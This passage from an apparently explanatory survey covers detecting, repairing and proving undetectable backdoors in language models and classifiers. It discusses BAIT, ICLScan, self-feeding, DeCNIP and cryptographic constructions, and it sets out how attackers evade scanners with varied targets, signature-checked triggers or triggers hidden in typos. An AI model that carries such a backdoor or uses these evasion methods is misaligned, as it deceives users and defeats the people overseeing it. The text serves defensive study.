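A user with the weights can also repair a model without first confirming that it has a backdoor, as long as the repair would do little harm to a clean model. The right part to change is hard to find, because an internal feature that reliably detects triggered prompts may not control the backdoor's behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch, while suppressing certain other features stopped it.

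*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes DeCNIP, a method that finds and suppresses neurons that behave differently when a trigger is present. The backdoors tested make a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. DeCNIP first uses gradients to find three-token strings that also make the model answer such requests. It then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with these strings against its average on harmful and harmless requests without them. Where the difference is large, it multiplies the neuron's weights by a small number, which nearly switches the neuron off.

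DeCNIP changed about 0.1% of neurons and cut the average attack success rate across five models and four attacks from 65.2% to 2.9%. The models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. Seven other defences left average success rates of 23% to 52%. The best of them, fine-tuning on safe answers, worked well on Gemma and two Qwen models but left rates above 50% on two Llama models. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, DeCNIP reduced the rate from 56.5% to 7.3%.

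The strings that DeCNIP found were mostly gibberish and bore little relation to the planted triggers. They may have been like the unrelated strings that the gradient searches in *ToxScreen* found, which a clean model can have too. Finding one is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor, even if it leads to a useful repair. Li, Han and colleagues also kept only strings that worked at least 90% as often as the original trigger, but a real defender doesn't know how often the trigger works. All their backdoors bypassed refusals, so the results provide little evidence about repairing a model that inserts insecure code.

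In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a way to remove a backdoor without looking for its trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that this removes the unknown backdoor too. They tested it on Qwen3-8B models that could use tools such as email and banking. The original triggers included place names, languages and internet addresses, and the target actions included deleting files and transferring money.

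In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the others stayed intact, and some changed so that the old trigger produced the new backdoor's action. Training the model to ignore the new trigger removed most of the remaining backdoors, and the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training the model instead to mention the trigger and refuse the malicious action achieved this in 14 of 18 runs.

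An attacker can make the repair harder by planting several backdoors together. The first step then erased only about 36% of them, though the full procedure still worked in 19 of 21 cases. The defender also has to avoid leaving behind the new backdoor planted for the repair, which still worked 1% to 2% of the time in three of 40 runs.

Even a successful repair may leave part of the backdoor in place. Huang and colleagues examined one repaired model that answered normally when given its old trigger. But words related to the backdoor were still among the ten that the activations in its intermediate layers most strongly favoured. The model could apparently still detect the trigger, and further training might link the trigger to a harmful action again.

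## BAIT, ICLScan and self-feeding, which test a language model by its outputs

Customers of a hosted language model usually can't run Microsoft's scanner, but they can send prompts and study the answers. BAIT, the Purdue scanner that had a perfect score in TrojAI, uses the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. ICLScan and self-feeding use only the text of the answers. So does Chain-of-Scrutiny, a filter that checks one answer at a time.

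### Why it is hard to search for a trigger in text

Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, because any class could be the target. But a language model's target can be any sentence. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Micheal! He is the best", which is seven tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ sequences of that length, too many to run a search for each.

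Even a defender who knew the target would struggle to find the trigger, because words can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the target in order, since one wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the target together, one target token at a time. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write "animal cruelty is a normal and acceptable practice" after the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". They then ran four search methods for 1,000 steps each, and all four ended with a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

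False triggers are a problem in text too. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which rightly makes a model more likely to answer "positive".

### How BAIT reconstructs the target

BAIT searches for the target and ignores the trigger. It can do this because a language model learns to predict each token of an answer from everything before it, including the answer's earlier tokens. Poisoned examples therefore teach the model to link each token of the target to the next, as well as the trigger to the target.

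Suppose 10,000 of a million training examples are poisoned, and each poisoned example has the answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". If ten clean answers also start with "We have kidnapped", the next word is "you" in at least 10,000 of the 10,010 answers with that opening. A model that learns these frequencies will continue with "you" even if the prompt contains no trigger.

Shen and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Write ε for the share of training examples that are poisoned, m for the number of tokens in the target and V for the size of the vocabulary. Let α be the probability that the model gives to the whole target when the trigger is present, and β the probability that it gives to the whole correct answer in a clean example. If a defender supplies the first t − 1 tokens of the target after an arbitrary prompt, the average probability of the next target token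 is at least roughly

ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)·(1−β^(1/m))/(V−1)]

The second term in the denominator stands for clean answers that happen to start like the target. With a large vocabulary this term is tiny, so ε almost cancels out and the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). For α = 0.8 and m = 10, that is 0.78 for the last token and more for the earlier ones. A low poisoning rate therefore does little to hide the target if the model has learned the backdoor well. But the theorem assumes that the target appears only in poisoned examples, which is a poor assumption for a first word such as "We" that also begins many ordinary answers.

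BAIT works like this:

1. Take one token from the vocabulary and put it at the start of the answer to each of 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. Measure the entropy of this average. If it is at least 1, abandon this first token. If it is 0.5 or less, add the most probable next token. In between, try the five most probable tokens and keep the one that makes the token after it easiest to predict.
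4. Continue until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the added tokens to get a score.
5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest score is above 0.9.

The third step let BAIT find the backdoor in a model with the kidnapping target. After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A simpler search that always took the most probable token missed the backdoor and produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored 0.37. BAIT looks one token further. After "We are", the most probable next token was "looking", at 0.17, but after "We have" it was "kidnapped", at 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". With 300 prompts instead of 20, "have" would already have been the most probable token after "We", at 0.68.

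### What BAIT finds and misses

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the main group of 122 models with seven or eight billion parameters, its average AUROC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five methods that search for triggers. The gap is partly due to the researchers having to adapt all five methods to a task they were not designed for. BAIT also separated clean and backdoored models perfectly among 20 larger ones, though these included only five of each type. A scan took about five minutes for a small Llama 2 model and 40 minutes for a Gemma model, whose vocabulary is eight times as large.

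Wang, Zhang and colleagues report a similar pattern while a model is in use. A backdoored model writes its target with unusually high and steady confidence, which a filter could look for.

An attacker can weaken the pattern by using several versions of the target. Shen and colleagues trained models to praise a politician called Micheal in 10 or 20 different phrasings. When 20% of the training examples were poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected it. At 10%, the backdoor worked about half the time and BAIT did not detect it. With 20 phrasings, the score was 0.53, no higher than for some clean models. The researchers consider this attack less harmful because it is unreliable.

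An attacker can also evade BAIT by scattering pieces of the target through clean answers, so that the model learns not to complete it. This brought the score just below 0.9 when 20% of the training examples were poisoned and another 20% were altered this way. But the model's performance on ordinary tasks fell by a third, and it produced the target on 9% of prompts without the trigger. A defender could also catch this model with a lower threshold, since an unpoisoned version scored 0.35.

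BAIT's main limitation is that it looks for a fixed sentence. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi et al., 2025) describes backdoors that make a model obey any harmful request containing the trigger. The output depends on the request, so BAIT has no single target to reconstruct. The same is true of a backdoor that adds a security flaw suited to the code the user requests. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), BAIT also missed backdoors triggered by the length of the prompt, although it raised no false alarms on clean models.

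If BAIT finds nothing, a defender can reasonably conclude that the model has no well-learned backdoor that outputs a fixed sentence. The model could still have a backdoor with varied or unreliable outputs.

### Which services return probabilities

A customer can run BAIT on a hosted model only if the service returns token probabilities. OpenAI's interface returned them when Shen and colleagues wrote their paper, but only for the 20 most probable tokens at each step. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to put backdoors into babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo, poisoning 20 of the 200 examples for each model. BAIT gave all three models a score above 0.99 and recovered two of the targets exactly, including a command to delete a database.

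All three models are old, and a provider can offer probabilities for one model and withhold them for another, so a customer has to check the interface of the particular model. *Probe before You Talk* assumes that customers can interact with hosted models only through text.

A customer who sees only the model's text can still estimate probabilities by sampling many answers and counting how often each one appears. Yi and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-turbo. It might work for BAIT too, because a token with an average probability of 0.9 should appear in about 18 of 20 sampled answers. However, BAIT's published tests used the probabilities themselves, and the customer would still need to choose the first word of the model's answer.

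The number of queries is another obstacle for a customer who pays for each one. Trying 32,000 first tokens on 20 prompts takes 640,000 queries before the search gets past the second token.

### ICLScan and the second backdoor

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. In *ICLScan*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2025) use this ability to give a model a temporary backdoor. They found that models that already have a backdoor adopt the new one much more readily than clean models do.

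The tester writes a prompt containing example questions and answers. Most of the examples are ordinary, but a few contain a new trigger invented by the tester and a malicious answer. The prompt ends with a question containing the same trigger. A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples and answer normally, while a backdoored model often gives the malicious answer. The tester repeats this and flags the model if the new trigger produces the malicious answer too often.

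Hasan and Hossain (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that the threshold is just below the share of examples that contain the new trigger. If two of 20 examples contain it, the tester would flag a model that gives the malicious answer 10% of the time. In a test with ten queries, a single malicious answer would then be enough to flag the model. A clean model that gave the malicious answer to 1% of queries would fail about one in ten such tests, so a careful tester would repeat any test that came back positive.

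*ICLScan* reports that its test had precision, recall and AUROC close to 1 across a range of models and attacks, and took only 10 to 20 queries. The closest rival had an average AUROC of 0.62. Bullwinkel and colleagues got worse results with ICLScan, which found fewer backdoors than their own scanner.

A tester has to know what type of target to look for, because the examples must include the malicious output. For instance, examples in which the model refuses to answer might not expose a backdoor that inserts a web link. Hasan and Hossain add that ICLScan can't detect backdoors whose malicious output keeps changing. Each test takes 20 queries, so a customer could easily try ten types of target, but a negative result would apply only to those ten.

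The way an attacker trains a backdoor may also affect whether it is detected. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) tested detectors that reconstruct triggers or learn from other models. These detectors did much worse when the backdoor had been trained more aggressively or more cautiously than is usual in benchmarks. The paper did not test ICLScan, but it could have the same weakness because its test depends on how strongly the model has learned its first backdoor.

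### Feeding a model its own answers

Self-feeding, Hasan and Hossain's own method, does not need probabilities or a guess at the type of target. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", and sends the model's answer back as the next prompt. This continues for up to ten steps, each in a new conversation with no memory of the earlier ones. The tester stops if an answer contains something recognisably malicious.

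They tested the method on six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Each had learned to respond to requests such as "show my login credentials" with the name of a type of attack. One chain with the Mistral model began with "What is Python?". After a few steps, the model was writing short replies such as "i can help! fill me in". At the eighth step it wrote "i need the database credentials with full access", and sending this back to the model activated the backdoor.

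The model's answers go where a user's message normally goes, so the model gradually starts to write like a user. Microsoft's scanner gets a similar effect by prompting the model to write the user's message. In Hasan and Hossain's fine-tuning data, 80% of the users' messages were triggers, so a model that imitated those users was likely to write a trigger. They acknowledge that realistic attacks poison only 1% to 3% of the data, and that the method might do much worse against such attacks.

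| Model | Parameters | Prompts that exposed the backdoor, out of 20 | Prompts that led to a false alarm on the clean version, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8 billion | 10 | 0 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 | 0 |
| Granite-4.0 | 3 billion | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 1 | 2 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0 | 0 |

Self-feeding exposed five of the six backdoored models. It worked for 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model, a recall of 19.2%. Sending the same prompt ten times worked for only one combination.

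Of its 25 alarms, 23 came from backdoored models, a precision of 92%. That figure would be much lower on a public hub, where nearly all models are presumably clean. Both false alarms came from the clean Llama model, so one of the six clean models would have failed the test. Its output mentioned surveillance cameras in one chain and included a made-up story about surveillance in another.

Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still caught the same five models, with at most 80 queries per model instead of 200. Hasan and Hossain recommend this shorter version, but they chose it after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new models.

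### Why twenty prompts are not twenty independent chances

Hasan and Hossain argue that the low recall per prompt matters little, because a defender needs only one prompt to work. If every prompt had an independent 19.2% chance of exposing a backdoor, the chance of all 20 failing would be 0.808²⁰, or 1.4%, and the method would catch 98.6% of backdoored models.

The results don't fit this calculation. At a rate of 19.2%, a model would have a 1.4% chance of passing all 20 tests, as Gemma-3 did, and a 0.2% chance of failing ten or more, as Qwen-3 did. Seeing both among six models would be very unlikely. More likely, some models are much easier to expose than others, so prompts sent to the same model tend to succeed or fail together. Further prompts may never expose a model like Gemma-3. Llama-3.2 and Phi-4 also nearly escaped detection. If their true rate is one prompt in 20, another set of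 20 prompts would miss each of them about 36% of the time.

A negative result from self-feeding is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. It shows that no chain reached a trigger whose output the tester could recognise. A trigger made of random characters would probably never come up, and a subtly wrong answer could pass unnoticed. Hasan and Hossain recommend the method to people who download models, as a first check that takes little compute. These people have the weights, so they can follow it with a white-box scan.

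### Checking one answer against its reasoning

Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) designed *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, a filter for people who can only exchange text with a model. They argue that a trigger takes the model straight to the attacker's answer without supporting reasoning. Suppose a trigger makes a model choose option C on every multiple-choice question. If the user asks the model to assess each option in turn, it may explain why B is correct, which conflicts with its choice of C.

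The user first gets the model's ordinary answer, then asks again with a worked example that shows how to assess each option before reaching a conclusion. One example was enough for all the tasks tested. The filter flags the input in any of these cases:

- The second answer differs from the first.
- The reasoning mentions a trigger or a special rule.
- The reasoning contradicts the first answer.

The user can make these checks or ask a language model to do it. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.

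Hasan and Hossain report that Chain-of-Scrutiny caught 79% to 95% of triggered inputs but also flagged up to 60% of clean inputs on mathematical tests. One likely reason is that models often correct a wrong first answer when they work through a maths problem, and the filter treats any change as a sign of an attack. Just asking the models to explain their answers caught about 30% of triggered inputs. Li and colleagues found that the filter helped more with more powerful models.

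These results may not apply to backdoors in a model's weights. Li and colleagues planted theirs by adding instructions and examples to the prompt, as a dishonest company that relays users' prompts to the model might do. The model might repeat the attacker's rule in its reasoning, where the filter would detect it, but a backdoor in the weights puts no such rule in the prompt to be repeated.

If the filter does not flag an answer, the user knows only that the answer agrees with the reasoning the model gave for it. The next input may still contain a trigger, and an attacker who controls the training could teach the model to write convincing reasons for the target answer.

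## The proof that some backdoors cannot be found

All the scanners described so far miss some backdoors. A better scanner would catch a few of these, but there are backdoors that no practical scanner can find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and secretly sells applicants instructions for changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan. Testing the model on past applications would not reveal the backdoor.

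### The detection game

Goldwasser and colleagues define an undetectable backdoor through a game. A tester receives either a clean model from an honest training method or a backdoored one from the attacker, and has to say which. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester does noticeably better than guessing. Before this, researchers had often called a backdoor undetectable because it got past the detectors of the day.

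Write A for the tester's program, h for a clean model and h′ for a backdoored one, and let A output 1 when it flags a model. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient A, the difference

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h′) = 1]|

is negligible. A tester that flags 5% of clean models will then flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, so its AUROC is about 0.5. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, a security setting such as the length of the attacker's key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n, as 2⁻ⁿ does. If testers get faster computers, the attacker can use a longer key.

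The game has black-box and white-box versions. The white-box version is harder for the attacker because a tester with the weights can also run any test that uses only queries, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out.

### A trigger that no one can forge

The black-box theorem applies to any classifier, however it was trained, and assumes only that digital signature schemes exist. In such a scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but no one without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature. These schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

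To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. A tester without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, so every query gets the answer the clean model would have given. Any efficient tester that could tell the backdoored model from the clean one could also forge signatures.

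The signature depends on the rest of the input, so a trigger copied from one loan application won't work on another. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor "non-replicable". Neural Cleanse and B3D look for one pattern that works on many inputs, which this backdoor doesn't have.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box theorem covers far fewer models. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features, which produces a network with one hidden layer. The trainer fills that layer with random weights and trains only the output layer. Each hidden neuron outputs the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs.

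The attacker draws the hidden weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Because of this pattern, adding a secret key to any input changes every hidden neuron's output to almost exactly its negative. For example, if two neurons output 0.8 and −0.3, and the output layer multiplies them by 1 and 2, the score is 0.2. With the key added, the neurons output about −0.8 and 0.3, the score becomes about −0.2, and the model changes its decision. To tell these weights from truly random ones, a tester would have to solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption meant to resist quantum computers relies on these problems being hard.

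The attacker runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and cheats only when drawing random numbers. A tester who has all the weights and the training data still does no better than guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another kind of network with one hidden layer. That proof assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables, is hard.

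### What the weights are worth

A tester who has the weights may be able to detect the signature backdoor, which a tester with only queries can't do. Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide the signature checker, so someone who examines the network might notice it and remove it. But the weights don't help anyone find a working trigger, because that would still mean forging a signature. White-box trigger inversion would therefore fail too, and the defender would have to recognise the checker itself. An attacker could make this harder by building the checker into a four-layer network that looks more like an ordinary trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this is possible for some signature checkers, though they can't prove that it hides them.

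The weights don't help a defender detect the random-features backdoor, so the kind of weight analysis that did well in TrojAI would do no better than chance. A defender would need information from outside the finished model, such as a triggered input. The same key works on every input, so anyone who has the original and triggered versions of an input can subtract one from the other to recover the key.

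The buyer could also supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the company used them to train the model. Producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The buyer would also have to specify the training method, so this approach suits someone who is renting computers better than someone who is paying for expertise.

Fine-tuning may leave the signature backdoor intact. On ordinary inputs the checker never finds a valid signature, so in most natural designs its weights receive no correction, much like the inactive neurons in Gu and colleagues' Swedish traffic-sign model. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make a whole network immune to gradient descent. The attacker combines three copies of it by majority vote. A small change to any one weight can't alter the vote, so every gradient is zero. But this version would be easy to notice,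 because fine-tuning it would have no effect.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to networks trained by any method, provided the developer obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The paper uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of equal size behave identically, it is infeasible to tell their obfuscated versions apart. In the paper's scenario, honest companies obfuscate their models to protect trade secrets, and a dishonest company plants a backdoor in its model before obfuscating it.

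The backdoored program contains a string R. It runs part of each input through a public scrambling function and activates the backdoor if the result is R. The attacker makes R by scrambling a secret value. If R were a random string, almost certainly no input would produce it, because the scrambling function turns n bits into 2n bits and so can reach at most one in every 2ⁿ possible outputs. The backdoor would then never activate, so the program would behave exactly like the clean one, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. A tester can't tell the attacker's R from a random string, and so can't tell the backdoored program from the clean one.

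For language models, the attacker hides the secret value in the wording of a prompt, for example in a pattern of typos. The released model contains an honest language model and a malicious one, and the hidden value switches between them. Kalavasis and colleagues assume a suitable way to hide the value exists. They acknowledge that a user could defeat this version by having another model correct the typos, but expect attackers to find ways around such fixes.

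| Backdoor | What the tester has | Which clean models it imitates | Assumption | Can an observer reuse a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | outputs | any classifier | one-way functions exist | no |
| Random features | weights and training data | networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | certain lattice problems are hard | yes |
| Obfuscated classifier | weights | any neural network that the developer obfuscates | one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | no |

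The obfuscation result has little bearing on the models people download today. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes this kind of obfuscation as still impractical. Developers of open-weight models don't obfuscate them, so an obfuscated download would stand out. Obfuscation also stops outsiders from reusing parts of a network for other tasks. Kalavasis and colleagues list this as an advantage, but many people download models for that kind of reuse.

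### Deeper networks

The random-features result is hard to extend to ordinary deep networks because the proof compares the attacker's weights with a known random distribution, and no one has a formula for the distribution of weights in a trained network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) presents a backdoor for modern networks, and defences based on the weights failed to stop it in experiments. The paper includes a proof for an idealised setting, but full white-box undetectability remains a conjecture.

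*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for a large class of deep networks, even a tester with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell backdoored models from honest ones, because their weights have nearly the same distribution. The loan company's trigger makes two nearly identical applications get different answers, whereas this backdoor causes some very different inputs to get unusually similar outputs. That might matter for a system that compares outputs to decide whether two inputs match, but it would not directly let an attacker choose a loan decision.

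### Attackers who can only poison data

These theorems describe what an expert who controls the training or the finished model could do. They do not show that the backdoors people usually build are hard to find, and scanners have caught many of those.

An attacker who can only poison training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that a model learns entirely from the labels of its training examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training that planted such a backdoor and obtain a model that recognises its triggers. If the rule that determines which inputs are triggers is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's model can't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work.

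Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success rate and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together for the rule that was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance for the rule based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The result is less useful to someone who has just downloaded a model, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a company investigating an attack might have. The proof covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, so it does not guarantee that anyone can detect the backdoor. It also excludes attackers who edit weights directly or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key.

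### When a filter can win

The 2022 theorems are about scanning a model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when a defender can instead recognise a trigger as it arrives. In the paper's game, the attacker chooses a clean model and then receives a random input to use as the trigger. The attacker builds a second model that gives a different answer on that input but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender, who can see all the weights, receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and has to say which.

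The random trigger is a real restriction, since attackers normally choose their own. Christiano and colleagues need it because otherwise the attacker could swap the roles of the clean and backdoored models, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

With unlimited computing power, the defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the available models can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the models are. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect model, trains a new model on them and runs it on the suspicious input. After repeating this many times, the defender flags the input if most of the new models label it differently from the suspect model.

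Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including a changed one, and is large enough to keep the average error of a new model below about 0.5%. A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to catch, because the defender can use a larger sample without including the attacker's changes.

Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever the models can be learned efficiently from examples. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all reasonably small computer circuits. Neural networks can implement any such circuit, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can protect all neural networks, even with full access to the weights. An efficient defence might still protect the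 networks that ordinary training produces.

Decision trees, which classify an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, can be defended in no more time than it takes to classify the input. If inputs are uniformly random, an answer that takes 20 questions to reach applies to only about one input in a million, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to be at the end of a long series of questions. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, a random input has at most a 0.1% chance of needing 20 questions or more, so the defender can flag any input that does. The defender needs to see inside the tree to do this.

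### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes stop a backdoor from working without checking whether the model has one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the model's outputs. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the average is nearly the same with or without the trigger. The method keeps the model accurate if the true answers vary smoothly with the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger, or one that still works when noise damages part of it.

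The attacker can also corrupt a whole neighbourhood of inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax-fraud model with a secret list of favoured people whose returns it always passes. If the model also passes every similar return, averaging the model's outputs over small changes to a return won't help. The paper's method therefore queries the model on random inputs elsewhere and works out the answer from the outputs.

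They explain the idea with a program that does arithmetic modulo a fixed number and gets most sums right. Suppose the program works modulo 100 and a user wants 3 + 5. The user picks a random number, say 40, and asks for 3 + 40 and 5 − 40, which are 43 and 65 modulo 100. The program then adds these to get 8. An attacker who had tampered only with the answer to 3 + 5 would gain nothing, because the user never asks for that sum. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer corrects occasional errors.

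This works for addition because the answers to different questions are related. For a machine-learning model, the defender has to assume a similar relationship in the true labels, but makes no assumption about how the attacker built the model. The model also has to be accurate on average, which the defender can test.

| What the true labels are close to | What the defender obtains | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
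| a "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs | a complete clean model | almost the same distribution of models whether or not the original had a backdoor |
| a linear function of n inputs | one clean answer at a time | error of at most δ, if the original's error is at most δ/20n on most inputs |
| a linear function plus harmless random noise | one clean answer at a time | errors grow more slowly with n, and the attacker can't bias the average answer |
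| a polynomial of degree d in n inputs | one clean answer at a time | errors grow by a factor of up to about (nd²)ᵈ |

In the linear case, suppose the defender wants the answer at 0 but doesn't trust the model there. If the model gives 9 at 4 and 21 at 10, the straight line through those points gives 1 at 0. With many inputs, the defender picks two random points on a line through the point of interest, estimates the answer from them, repeats this several times and takes the median estimate. The number of queries does not depend on the number of inputs, and the defender needs no labelled examples. But small errors at distant points become larger ones at the point of interest. With 100 inputs, the guarantee allows an error of 0.001 in the original model to grow to 2.

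A Fourier-heavy function combines a limited number of patterns in the inputs, each with a substantial weight. Shallow decision trees are one example. Any accurate model of such a function must reflect the same patterns, with or without a backdoor. The defender finds these patterns through queries, then builds a new model by estimating their weights from trusted labelled examples, so the new model contains none of the attacker's choices.

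All these methods need only black-box access, so a customer of a hosted model could use them even against a backdoor that cannot be detected from the weights. Repairs such as unlearning and pruning need the weights and have no comparable guarantee. But the methods of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require the defender to know how the inputs are distributed, and their proofs do not cover photographs or ordinary text. Most of the tasks they do cover are simple enough that a defender with enough labelled data could train a new model instead.
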